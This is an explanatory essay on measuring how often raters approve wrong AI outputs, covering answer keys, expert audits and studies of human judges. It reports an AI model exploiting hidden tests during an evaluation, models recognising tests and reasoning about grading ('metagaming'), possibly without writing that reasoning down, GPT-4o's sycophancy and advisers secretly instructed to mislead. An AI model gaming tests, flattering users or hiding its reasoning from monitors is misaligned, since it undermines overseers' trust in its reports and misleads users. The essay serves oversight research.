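In medicine, law and many other fields, the labels have to come from people, and experts often disagree. METR gave maintainers 47 human-written patches that their own projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. But they rated about 85% of the patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches, which a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish from larger problems.

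Researchers often drop doubtful items. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of worked solutions that experts checked for errors. In its set of difficult medical questions, the experts marked 222 of 319 samples as reliable, meaning unambiguous and ready to use. Filtering makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it probably also leaves the easier cases, so raters may do better on them than on the full set.

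### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can also insert an error into an output they know to be correct. FindTheFlaws contains many such errors in fields including medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. For some items, a model inserted the flaw on request, and people reviewed and sometimes rewrote the result. For a set of hard science questions, experts wrote the flawed solutions themselves. Other errors arose in models' own answers to questions chosen to elicit mistakes.

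The labels record what the error is or where it occurs, so a study can measure whether a rater rejected an output for the right reason. Recchia and colleagues include arguments that correctly judge a computer program to be wrong but misidentify the fault. A yes-or-no label would mark a rater who made such an argument as correct. But someone who rejects a wrong program because of an imaginary fault may well approve the next wrong program. Recchia and colleagues argue that a correct verdict alone is poor evidence that a method of checking will work on harder problems.

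A person or model chooses planted errors, whereas training on approval favours whichever errors raters fail to notice. The false positive rate (FPR) on planted errors therefore measures how well raters catch those errors, and can't show whether the policy's own errors have become more convincing. It still provides a baseline. If raters catch the same share of planted errors throughout a study but fewer and fewer of the policy's errors, the policy's outputs have changed rather than the raters.

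### When the key is wrong

Even a small share of wrong labels can badly distort an estimate of the false positive rate (FPR). Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and raters approve 95% of the correct outputs and 10% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that the answer key mislabels a random 5% of each group.

The key then marks 45 correct outputs as wrong and 5 wrong outputs as correct. In total it marks 140 outputs as wrong, of which 95 really are. Raters approve 10% of those 95, but they also approve 95% of the 45 correct ones:

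$$\text{measured FPR} = \frac{0.95 \times 45 + 0.10 \times 95}{45 + 95} = \frac{52.25}{140} \approx 37\%$$

The true false positive rate is 10%. Most of the apparent false positives are correct outputs that the raters were right to approve. The true positive rate hardly changes, at 94.5%, because only 5 wrong outputs are mixed in with 855 correct ones. The approval gap changes sign, from −3.5 points to +0.5.

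If $e$ is the key's error rate and $c$ the share correct, the general formula is

$$\text{measured FPR} = \frac{c\,e\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-c)(1-e)\cdot\text{FPR}}{c\,e + (1-c)(1-e)}$$

The distortion grows as the policy improves, because raters have more correct outputs to mislabel and there are fewer wrong ones to outweigh them. The next table keeps the same raters and 5% error rate.

| Correct outputs in 1,000 | True FPR | Measured FPR |
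|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10% | 16% |
| 800 | 10% | 25% |
| 900 | 10% | 37% |
| 950 | 10% | 52.5% |

In a study that followed a policy from 60% to 95% correct, the measured FPR would more than triple, even though the raters were as good as before and the errors were no harder to spot. A policy that learned to mislead its raters would produce the same pattern. If the FPR rises while a policy becomes more accurate, interpreting the rise therefore requires an estimate of the answer key's error rate.

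The repair takes fairly little work. In the example, experts would need to recheck only the 52 or so outputs that the key marks as wrong and the raters approve. Correcting those labels brings the estimate down to 9.8%. But rechecking only that group cannot raise the estimate, so experts should also sample the outputs that the key marks as correct and the raters approve.

That second check matters most when the key has the same errors as the raters. The example assumes that the key's errors are random. If a test suite omits rare inputs and a hurried rater overlooks them too, the tests will pass the same wrong outputs that fool the rater, and the measured FPR will be too low.

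Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed and called that relatively low, so 5% isn't a pessimistic figure. OpenAI's estimate for SWE-Bench Pro, another respected benchmark, was much higher, at 30%. These aren't directly error rates for labels, because a flawed task doesn't mislabel every output.

### Sandwiching

A study also needs raters who are worse at the task than the policy, because that is when people expect approval to fail. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, provides such raters by using a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the procedure. Non-experts try to make the model perform the task reliably, using any method except help from experts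 or anything experts have written. Once the non-experts are convinced they have succeeded, experts examine the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model trained under expert supervision.

In their own, simpler experiment, participants could question the model but not train it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Five people answered specialised exam questions. Another five answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each, which wasn't enough time to read the story. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

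That result is encouraging about people's ability to use an unreliable assistant, but it isn't evidence about training on approval, because nobody trained the model to win these participants' approval. Wen et al. and Kenton et al. added that training, again using known answers in place of experts.

In 2022 it was easy to find experts who were better than the model. Models have since overtaken experts on many tasks, where the original design no longer works. Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision, but an expert who disagrees with a more able policy may be wrong. Researchers can still weaken the raters and take labels from a source that doesn't require anyone to be better than the policy, such as a proof checker.

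This arrangement is a reasonable stand-in for raters who lack time or training, but a poorer one for raters who face work that no person understands. Someone who has no time to read a story still knows that the answer is in it, and could find it in half an hour. If a policy's argument depended on ideas that no specialist had mastered, the rater might not know what to check, and more time might not help. No experiment that relies on today's experts to judge correctness can reproduce that situation.

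### Whether the results carry over to tasks without answers

An obvious objection to all of these methods is that they may rely on the wrong tasks. People expect oversight to fail on long research projects, strategic advice or judgments about whether another AI model is safe, and none of these has an answer key. Problems that do have answer keys tend to be short and self-contained, with one definite answer.

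Raters never see the answer key, so a question about a long story is just as hard for them to check in five minutes whether or not someone has recorded the answer. The kinds of error may still differ between tasks with a key and tasks without one. A wrong answer about a story conflicts with something in the text, while bad strategic advice may contain only true statements but omit an important one. Raters who are good at spotting contradictions may be poor at noticing omissions.

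Bad results on tasks with known answers carry over to harder-to-check work more readily than good results do. If training on approval makes a model more convincing but no more correct on these tasks, it would be strange to trust the same raters where checking is harder. Good results are much less reassuring. Recchia and colleagues make a similar point about debate, in which two models argue before a judge. They note that early results are favourable but that the trend may break down as questions get harder. Even a bad result carries over only if the raters in the experiment were about as capable as those used in practice. For example, a failure under a five-minute limit doesn't prove that raters with an hour would fail.

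Researchers can also find labels for some harder tasks. Raters can assess the argument for a forecast before the event, and the outcome then shows whether the forecast was right. They can also assess an informal proof while a proof checker verifies the formal version. Neither method works for advice or open-ended research. Results on labelled tasks can show that a training method is unsafe to rely on, but they can't show that it is safe for tasks without labels.

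### Keeping the labels out of the policy's reach

Labels can influence a policy even when they aren't part of the reward. If developers use the labels to choose a checkpoint or adjust training settings, they will favour policies that happen to do well on those particular problems. The final measurement therefore needs labelled problems that weren't used for these decisions.

The answers may also have been in the policy's training data before the study began. OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified no longer meaningfully measured programming ability, partly because of such contamination. A policy that has memorized the answers will be correct more often on the test problems than on new ones, so the approval gap will look smaller than it is. A judge that has memorized them will catch errors there that it would miss elsewhere, so its FPR will look too low.

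Some models find the labels during the test. METR (2026) reports that on one software task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. On another, it recovered hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's score depended heavily on how the evaluators treated such cheating. In a study of raters, an output obtained this way would count as correct, and a rater who noticed the cheating and rejected the output would appear to have made a mistake. It is safest to store the labels on a separate system and apply them after the policy has finished.

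### Policies that recognise a test

A policy may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, a capacity called evaluation awareness. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did recognise this. OpenAI's system card for the more recent GPT-6 Astra includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, and in 50.6% at maximum effort. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

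According to the highlights listed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz infers that, without a change of course, future models in the series will always be aware of evaluations.

If a policy takes more care when it suspects a test, it will make errors less often than in ordinary use, and the measured approval gap will be too small. If the suspicion leads it to try to work out what the grader wants, approval may rise without any gain in correctness.

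Apollo's figures come from scenarios about deception and sabotage, which may be easier to recognise as tests than mathematics problems. OpenAI found such a difference in research published in March 2026, which tracked its model o3 through a stage of training meant to raise its capabilities. The share of samples in which o3 remarked that this might be an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests.

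However, metagaming increased on both kinds of test. This is OpenAI's term for a broader habit, reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. On an impossible programming task, for instance, the model's reasoning covered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work. Such reasoning need not mention whether the task is real, so in a study with an answer key, the absence of remarks about being tested is only weak evidence that a model isn't metagaming. Metagaming isn't proof of misconduct, since OpenAI saw it alongside both good and bad behaviour.

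These figures count only what a model writes down. On a task that gave o3 an incentive to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the end of that training stage and release. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or still did so without writing it down.

Researchers who run their own training can avoid part of the problem by setting aside test problems at random from the same supply as the training problems, presenting them in the same format and marking them later. The policy then has no cue to tell test problems from training problems, so recognition doesn't bias comparisons between checkpoints. This doesn't establish how the policy behaves with real users. In a sample of internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations. On the impossible programming task,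 the released version of o3 metagamed in 58.3% of samples. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a gap that size is a reason to be cautious about applying results from test problems to ordinary use.

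## Expert audits of outputs that raters have scored

When a task has no answer key, gold labels usually have to come from experts, who can examine only a small share of the outputs that raters have scored. In an audit, the experts examine a sample chosen so that their findings apply to the rest.

### Drawing the sample and hiding the verdicts

The auditors start with a complete list of the outputs that raters scored at each checkpoint, including those the raters rejected. They divide the list into groups and draw outputs at random from each, taking a larger share from the groups where they expect more mistakes. If they sampled the whole list at random instead, the experts would spend most of their time on correct outputs that raters had approved.

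Dividing the list by the raters' verdict alone does little to make the estimate of the FPR more precise. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 outputs are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct outputs and 30% of the wrong ones. They approve 8,400 outputs, and 300 of those are wrong. For the most precise estimate, the experts would devote about 82% of their effort to approved outputs, which is close to those outputs' 84% share of the list.

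Getting a second opinion on the approved outputs helps more. If a separate judge objects to 840 of them, including 200 of the 300 errors, oversampling the disputed outputs cuts the number of expert labels needed by about two-fifths compared with a purely random sample. The experts still have to examine some outputs that the judge accepted, because the raters and the judge both missed the other 100 errors.

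The auditors should hide the raters' verdicts from the experts, who may look less hard for faults in an answer they know was approved. They should also hide which checkpoint produced each output, mix outputs from all checkpoints in random order, and give every expert some from each. Otherwise, if a stricter expert judged the later outputs, the difference in strictness would look like an effect of training. Hiding the checkpoint may not work if later outputs are noticeably longer or more polished. The auditors can test whether it worked by asking the experts afterwards to guess which outputs came from later in training.

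The experts answer the same question as the raters, but they need more time and better tools, because otherwise their audit would only add more ratings. They might run the code, look up the references or work through the problem themselves before reading the policy's answer.

### Reweighting to the full set

Because the auditors oversampled some groups, they have to weight the experts' verdicts. Each audited output represents others in its group, so its weight is the size of the group divided by the number of outputs audited from it.

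Keegan Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, used this method on a scheduling system for home-care agencies. When an agency needs to fill a shift, a language model decides which caregivers to contact. Wang trained a smaller model to copy about 11,600 of the larger model's recorded decisions, then compared the two on 880 other cases. The smaller model approved 23.2% of the caregivers whom the recorded decisions had rejected. When Wang reran the larger model on a sample of its own prompts, it approved 21.8% of the caregivers it had previously rejected, so the smaller model looked hardly more lenient.

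The recorded decisions were a poor standard, however, because the larger model repeated its earlier answer only 72.7% of the time. Wang therefore had a professional scheduler judge 192 cases blind. These included all 77 cases where the tuned model disagreed with the recorded decisions, and random samples of the cases where the two agreed. This table shows the counts implied by the published rates.

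| | Cases | Audited | Weight | Scheduler would reject | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 568 | 66 | 8.6 | 7 | 60.2 |
| Only the tuned model approves | 71 | 71 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Only the recorded decision approves | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both reject | 235 | 49 | 4.8 | 47 | 225.4 |
| Total | 880 | 192 | | 81 | 312.7 |

After weighting, the tuned model wrongly approved 85.2 of 312.7 caregivers by the scheduler's standard, a rate of 0.273. The recorded decisions wrongly approved 62.2, or 0.199. Without the weights, the rates would have been 0.40 for the model and 0.11 for the recorded decisions, because the sample contained so many disagreements.

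The recorded decisions were misleading in two ways. The 60 or so caregivers whom both models wrongly approved counted as correct approvals. All 71 caregivers whom only the tuned model approved counted as errors, although the scheduler agreed with the tuned model on 46 of them.

The tuned model also rejected a much smaller share of suitable caregivers than the recorded decisions did (2.4% versus 9.8%), and its overall accuracy was slightly higher (88.8% versus 86.6%). But the difference between the rates of correct and wrong approval (TPR − FPR) was 0.70 for both, so the model had mostly become more lenient.

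The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either rate. The estimate of 60 shared wrong approvals is based on seven audited cases. If the scheduler had rejected four of those caregivers instead of seven, the rates would have been about 0.21 and 0.13, but the difference between them would hardly have changed, because it comes from the disagreements, all of which the scheduler examined.

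All the labels came from one scheduler, and Wang notes that people generally contact fewer caregivers than language models do, even when every caregiver is suitable. Some of the "wrong" approvals may therefore reflect the scheduler's habits. The tuned model was also trained to copy decisions, not to maximize approval. The study therefore illustrates how an audit can change a conclusion, but it does not test whether training on approval makes a model misleading.

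### How many outputs an audit needs

Suppose auditors want to detect a rise in the FPR from 30% to 40% between two checkpoints. By convention, they want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and accept a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general formula for comparing two groups. With expert labels alone it becomes

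$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong outputs needed at each checkpoint, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. For 30% and 40% the answer is 354. A common variant, which pools the two rates when setting the threshold for significance, gives 356.

Only wrong outputs count towards this total, but without an answer key the experts have to check the correct ones too. If the policy is right 90% of the time, they must check about 3,560 outputs at each checkpoint to find 356 wrong ones, which takes 1,780 hours at half an hour per output. The next table uses the pooled variant and assumes a purely random sample.

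| Rise in FPR to detect | Wrong outputs per checkpoint | Outputs if 60% are correct | Outputs if 90% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 93 | 233 | 930 |
| 30% to 40% | 356 | 890 | 3,560 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,377 | 3,443 | 13,770 |

Detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as much work. An audit of a few hundred outputs from a fairly accurate policy can therefore detect a collapse in the raters' checking but would probably miss a moderate decline. If such an audit finds no significant change, that is weak evidence that nothing changed.

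Using the same problems at both checkpoints usually makes the comparison more precise, because differences in difficulty cancel out. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared machine translation systems on six datasets. Judging two systems on different texts instead of the same ones raised the variance of the estimated difference by an average of 16% on one dataset and 181% on another. The benefit is smaller for the FPR, since only problems that both checkpoints got wrong form usable pairs.

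### Combining expert labels with cheap ones

Auditors usually have far more verdicts from raters than labels from experts. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses both. For the share of correct outputs, its basic form is

$$\text{estimated share correct} = \text{approval}_{\text{all}} - \left(\text{approval}_{\text{audited}} - \text{correct}_{\text{audited}}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the approval gap in the audited sample. Suppose raters approve 66% of 10,000 outputs, and experts audit 200 of them at random. If raters approved 68% of those 200 and the experts find 61% correct, the gap is 7 points. Subtracting it from 66% gives an estimate that 59% of all the outputs are correct. The experts' labels alone would give 61%, but the raters' verdicts suggest that the audited outputs were slightly better than average.

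The rater's bias doesn't distort the estimate, because the audited sample measures that bias and the formula subtracts it. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), intervals that skipped this correction and treated a model's predictions as true labels missed the correct value. Gao and colleagues found that intervals meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time did so about 30% of the time when they were based only on one language-model judge. Combining the judge's scores with human labels brought this close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from human labels alone.

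Auditors can instead estimate the raters' TPR and FPR from the audited outputs and put them into the earlier formula for correctness, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this estimator in large samples.

The saving depends on how closely the raters' verdicts follow the expert ones. Chen, Guo and Li show that, in a refined version of the method that gives uninformative verdicts less weight, the number of expert labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the two. For yes-or-no verdicts, this correlation is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Raters' verdicts become less useful to the audit as the raters become worse at checking. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the MCC was 0.62 at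 the start, which would save a little under 40% of the labels. When the policy had improved to 800 correct outputs and the FPR had risen to 50%, the MCC was 0.42, and the saving would be under 20%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a more general limit. If a judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers, no unbiased method of this kind can cut the number of expert labels by more than half, however many verdicts it uses. The result also covers human raters, but it doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, so larger reductions remain possible there.

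Like the Rogan–Gladen estimator, prediction-powered inference needs new expert labels at every checkpoint. Its basic formula also assumes that the auditors chose the outputs at random in advance. If they oversampled disputed outputs, they have to apply the weights described above. If they choose what to label next after seeing earlier results, they need one of the newer adaptive methods that *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reviews. With few labels, the standard significance test can produce too many false positives, and Gao and colleagues found a permutation test more reliable.

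### When experts disagree

All this assumes that an expert's verdict can serve as a gold label. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented messages from users in distress. They scored each response on eight qualities, using five-point scales with written descriptions, without knowing which model had written it.

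Their agreement was poor. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Even for correctness, defined as conformity with clinical evidence, the correlation was only 0.204. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, fell to −0.203 for how clearly a response set out the AI's limitations. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and negative values are worse than chance.

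The disagreement was greatest for responses to hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least for those about attention-deficit disorder.

These figures somewhat exaggerate how far apart the psychiatrists were. The intraclass correlation is low when the responses are all of similar quality, even if raters differ only slightly, and the average deviation was about half a point on the five-point scale. But much of the disagreement was systematic. On the AI's limitations, one psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 because they didn't explicitly remind the user that the response came from an AI and not a professional. Another considered a suggestion to seek professional help enough. In 163 of the 170 cases where the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2.

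Averaging the scores doesn't solve this problem, since the average of 4 and 2 is 3, which neither psychiatrist would defend. Adding more experts would make the average steadier but wouldn't settle which standard is right.

A study of training can still be useful when experts disagree, because the change in the FPR matters more than its exact level. Auditors can have several experts judge the same outputs independently and calculate a separate FPR for each expert. If the FPR rises by every expert's standard, their disagreement about its level matters much less. If it rises for one expert and falls for another, the study has no usable gold label for that question. Auditors can also split a broad question into narrower ones. For example, two psychiatrists who disagree about how an AI should describe its limits may agree that a stated dose is dangerous.

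### When experts are misled

Experts can also agree and be wrong. A specialist may miss the same errors as a hurried rater, and this can hide the change that the audit is meant to detect. Suppose two checkpoints each produce 100 wrong outputs, and raters approve 30 from the first and 40 from the second. The experts recognise every error that the raters rejected. Of the errors that the raters approved, they recognise 25 from the first checkpoint and 20 from the second. The measured FPR then falls slightly, from 26% (25 out of 95) to 25% (20 out of 80), while the true FPR rises from 30% to 40%.

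A first reading of a proof can be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI released a model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level math problems (OpenAI, 2026). The company initially thought the proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but withdrew that judgment after the project's official commentary and further analysis by other readers. This is a single case, and a company is hardly a neutral judge of its own model's work, but it is a good reason to use readers who have no stake in the result and to give them time to reread a proof.

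Auditors can measure how often experts miss errors by adding outputs with planted errors to the sample, though experts may miss a larger share of the policy's own errors than of the planted ones. Where a formal check is possible, such as a proof checker or a much larger set of tests, auditors can run it on a sample of the outputs the experts accepted. Without such a check, an FPR measured against expert labels is best read as an estimate of how often raters approve errors that experts can recognise.

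### User approval and testers' doubts about GPT-4o

Even an informal expert check can reveal a problem that rater approval does not. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release the update.

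The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update based on the users' approval.

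The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It called the launch "the wrong call" and said it would block future releases over such concerns even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

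The case is good evidence that a company can see approval and expert opinion diverge and follow the wrong one. It doesn't measure an approval gap, because OpenAI gave no figures for approval or expert opinion and the testers weren't checking a sample of answers that users had rated. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward, since OpenAI made several changes at once. An audit could have made the testers' unease easier to act on. Experts could have reviewed answers that users liked from both versions, without knowing which version produced each answer, and counted how many endorsed a false belief or a harmful plan.

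### Using expert feedback to correct the reward

Developers can also use expert judgments to decide when to stop training and repair the reward. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A cheap judge, based on the same model as the policy, supplied the reward. Training soon led to overoptimisation, in which the judge's scores kept rising after the quality of the work had begun to fall.

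In one version of Ye and Benton's method, training paused every 50 steps while an expert scored about 100 new outputs. If the expert's average score had dropped significantly, they collected written feedback from the expert, used it to rewrite the judge's instructions, and resumed training from there. They checked often because they found overoptimisation difficult to reverse. The expert spent most of their time on these checks and on choosing between possible judges.

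The benchmark was a policy trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments. For stories, the uncorrected judge achieved 8% of that policy's improvement. Rewriting the judge's instructions raised this to about 35%, with roughly 50 times fewer expert judgments than direct training. Retraining the judge on the expert's written feedback achieved about 80% with up to 20 times fewer judgments, and the full improvement with about 3 times fewer. For research plans, retraining achieved the full improvement with 10 times fewer.

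When the judge was retrained only on the expert's numerical scores, without the written comments, it was much easier to exploit, and story quality began to fall within 200 steps of each update.

The "expert" in these experiments was a stronger language model. It could supply thousands of detailed reviews, and another model may learn its standards more easily than those of a panel of people who disagree. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. Their results support using frequent small checks to notice falling quality, but 100 outputs are far too few to measure a change in the FPR, because if 90 are correct, only 10 wrong ones are left to estimate it from.

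An expert whose feedback shapes the reward is no longer an independent check. Ye and Benton used the same expert to guide the judge and to score the final policy, so the expert's scores couldn't reveal outputs that exploited the expert's blind spots. A developer who follows their method would need a second group of experts for the final audit.

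## How often raters approve wrong answers

Raters approve some wrong answers even when the policy hasn't been trained on their approval, so the effect of training should be measured as the increase over that baseline rate. The baseline depends heavily on the kind of error and how the raters work. In recent experiments, it has ranged from about one in ten wrong outputs to nine in ten.

### Judgments with and without AI help

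Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid online participants in July and August 2026. The 3,957 items came from eight datasets, and the tasks included judging whether a robot's plan was safe, judging whether a chatbot was lying, and answering factual questions. The researchers looked for datasets on which an AI model scored below 70%, so people probably made more mistakes on these items than they would on everyday questions.

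Three people typically answered each item in each of three conditions, and the most common answer counted as the group's. In the first condition, people had no help. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order. In the third, Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the parts it was confident about. The table shows how often the groups were right. The figures for items the AI got right are derived from the paper's other figures.

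| | Items the AI got right | Items the AI got wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, items sorted by Sonnet's answers | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| No help, items sorted by Gemini's answers | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

With Sonnet's help, people's overall accuracy hardly changed, but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell by almost half. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed that the help made people much less useful as a check on the AI.

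Even without help, people did far worse on the items the AI got wrong, because questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. So a rater's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many of a model's errors they will catch.

Participants answered the items themselves instead of judging the AI's answers, so these figures aren't false-positive rates (FPRs). Because a group that answered correctly disagreed with any wrong answer from Sonnet, unassisted groups agreed with at most 63.3% of Sonnet's wrong answers, and groups with Sonnet's help agreed with at most 79.4%. The true shares are lower if some groups made a different mistake from Sonnet's.

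The robot-plan task is closer to a test of approval, since people had to say whether each plan was safe. Unassisted groups judged about 10% of the detailed unsafe plans to be safe. The figure was 19% with Sonnet's candidate answers and 15% with Gemini's subtasks.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so the assisted groups may have differed from the unassisted ones in skill or care. Such differences could explain a general fall in accuracy, but not easily why accuracy rose on items the AI got right and fell on items it got wrong. More likely, people moved towards the AI's answers. The study can't show which kind of help is worse, because each kind came from only one model.

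Sometimes Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the list was right. Among people who chose a listed answer in these cases, only 11% picked the right one on the lie-detection items and 16% on items about which of two replies a user had preferred. Picking at random from a list of two or three would have done better, which suggests that the wrong candidates were persuasive.

### Faulty code approved with confidence

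In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people using an AI coding agent to write short Python functions. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The instructions included a warning that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

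In one task, the agent's code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. A participant could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants handed over code with the silent defect still in it in 43 of 71 cases (61%). In four of those cases, they had noticed the defect but failed to fix it. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when participants fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Discarding verdicts that raters felt unsure about would therefore have removed few of the mistakes.

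In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the code than run the required checks, but often in ways that couldn't reveal the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are statements in code about what must be true when the code runs. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. If judging an incorrect assertion inaccurately means accepting it, they accepted about 51% of incorrect assertions (the FPR), and TPR − FPR was only 0.23. Adding plain-language explanations brought no overall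 benefit.

### Helpful advice and correct advice

Some experiments record whether people found an AI helpful, which is closer to a thumbs-up than to a judgment of correctness. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI advisers. One was neutral, one was secretly instructed to promote a worse option, and one was given a similar instruction plus a set of established manipulation tactics. Participants made hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones.

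The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the experiment in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the misaligned advisers raised a participant's odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight times. Adding manipulation tactics didn't reliably increase the effect.

| Share calling the adviser helpful | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
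|---|---|---|
| Neutral adviser | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Secret instruction | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Secret instruction and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

In the emotional scenarios, the adviser with only a secret instruction scored less than one percentage point below the neutral adviser. A reward based on these ratings would barely have favoured the honest adviser.

The experiment measures perceived helpfulness, so it doesn't provide a false positive rate (FPR). People can find a conversation useful and still doubt the recommendation. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of participants with the secretly instructed adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 28.9% of those whose adviser also used tactics. The advisers misled people because the experimenters told them to, so the result doesn't show that training on approval would produce such behaviour.

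People can even rate a model higher when it misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. Participants rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the theory.

### Time, expertise, sources and pay

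Raters who check for longer tend to miss fewer errors, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The study didn't assign different time limits, and some of the extra time must have gone into repairing faults participants had already found. Extra time also doesn't help a rater who spends it rerunning the same example, and Shi and colleagues found that much longer completion times didn't consistently bring higher accuracy.

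Expertise made a larger difference in the coding study. Beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is what one would expect. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

Expertise may protect less when a model argues for the wrong answer. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, gave 225 physicians cases from neurocritical care, their own field. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions. Physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time when the model was instructed to steer them towards correct options, and 49% of the time when it was instructed to steer them towards harmful ones. More clinical experience gave no clear protection,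 and 141 of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision under the harmful instructions reported nothing unusual about the model. The physicians were making decisions with an adviser rather than approving finished answers. The study also compares specialists only with one another, so it doesn't show that lay people would have done as well.

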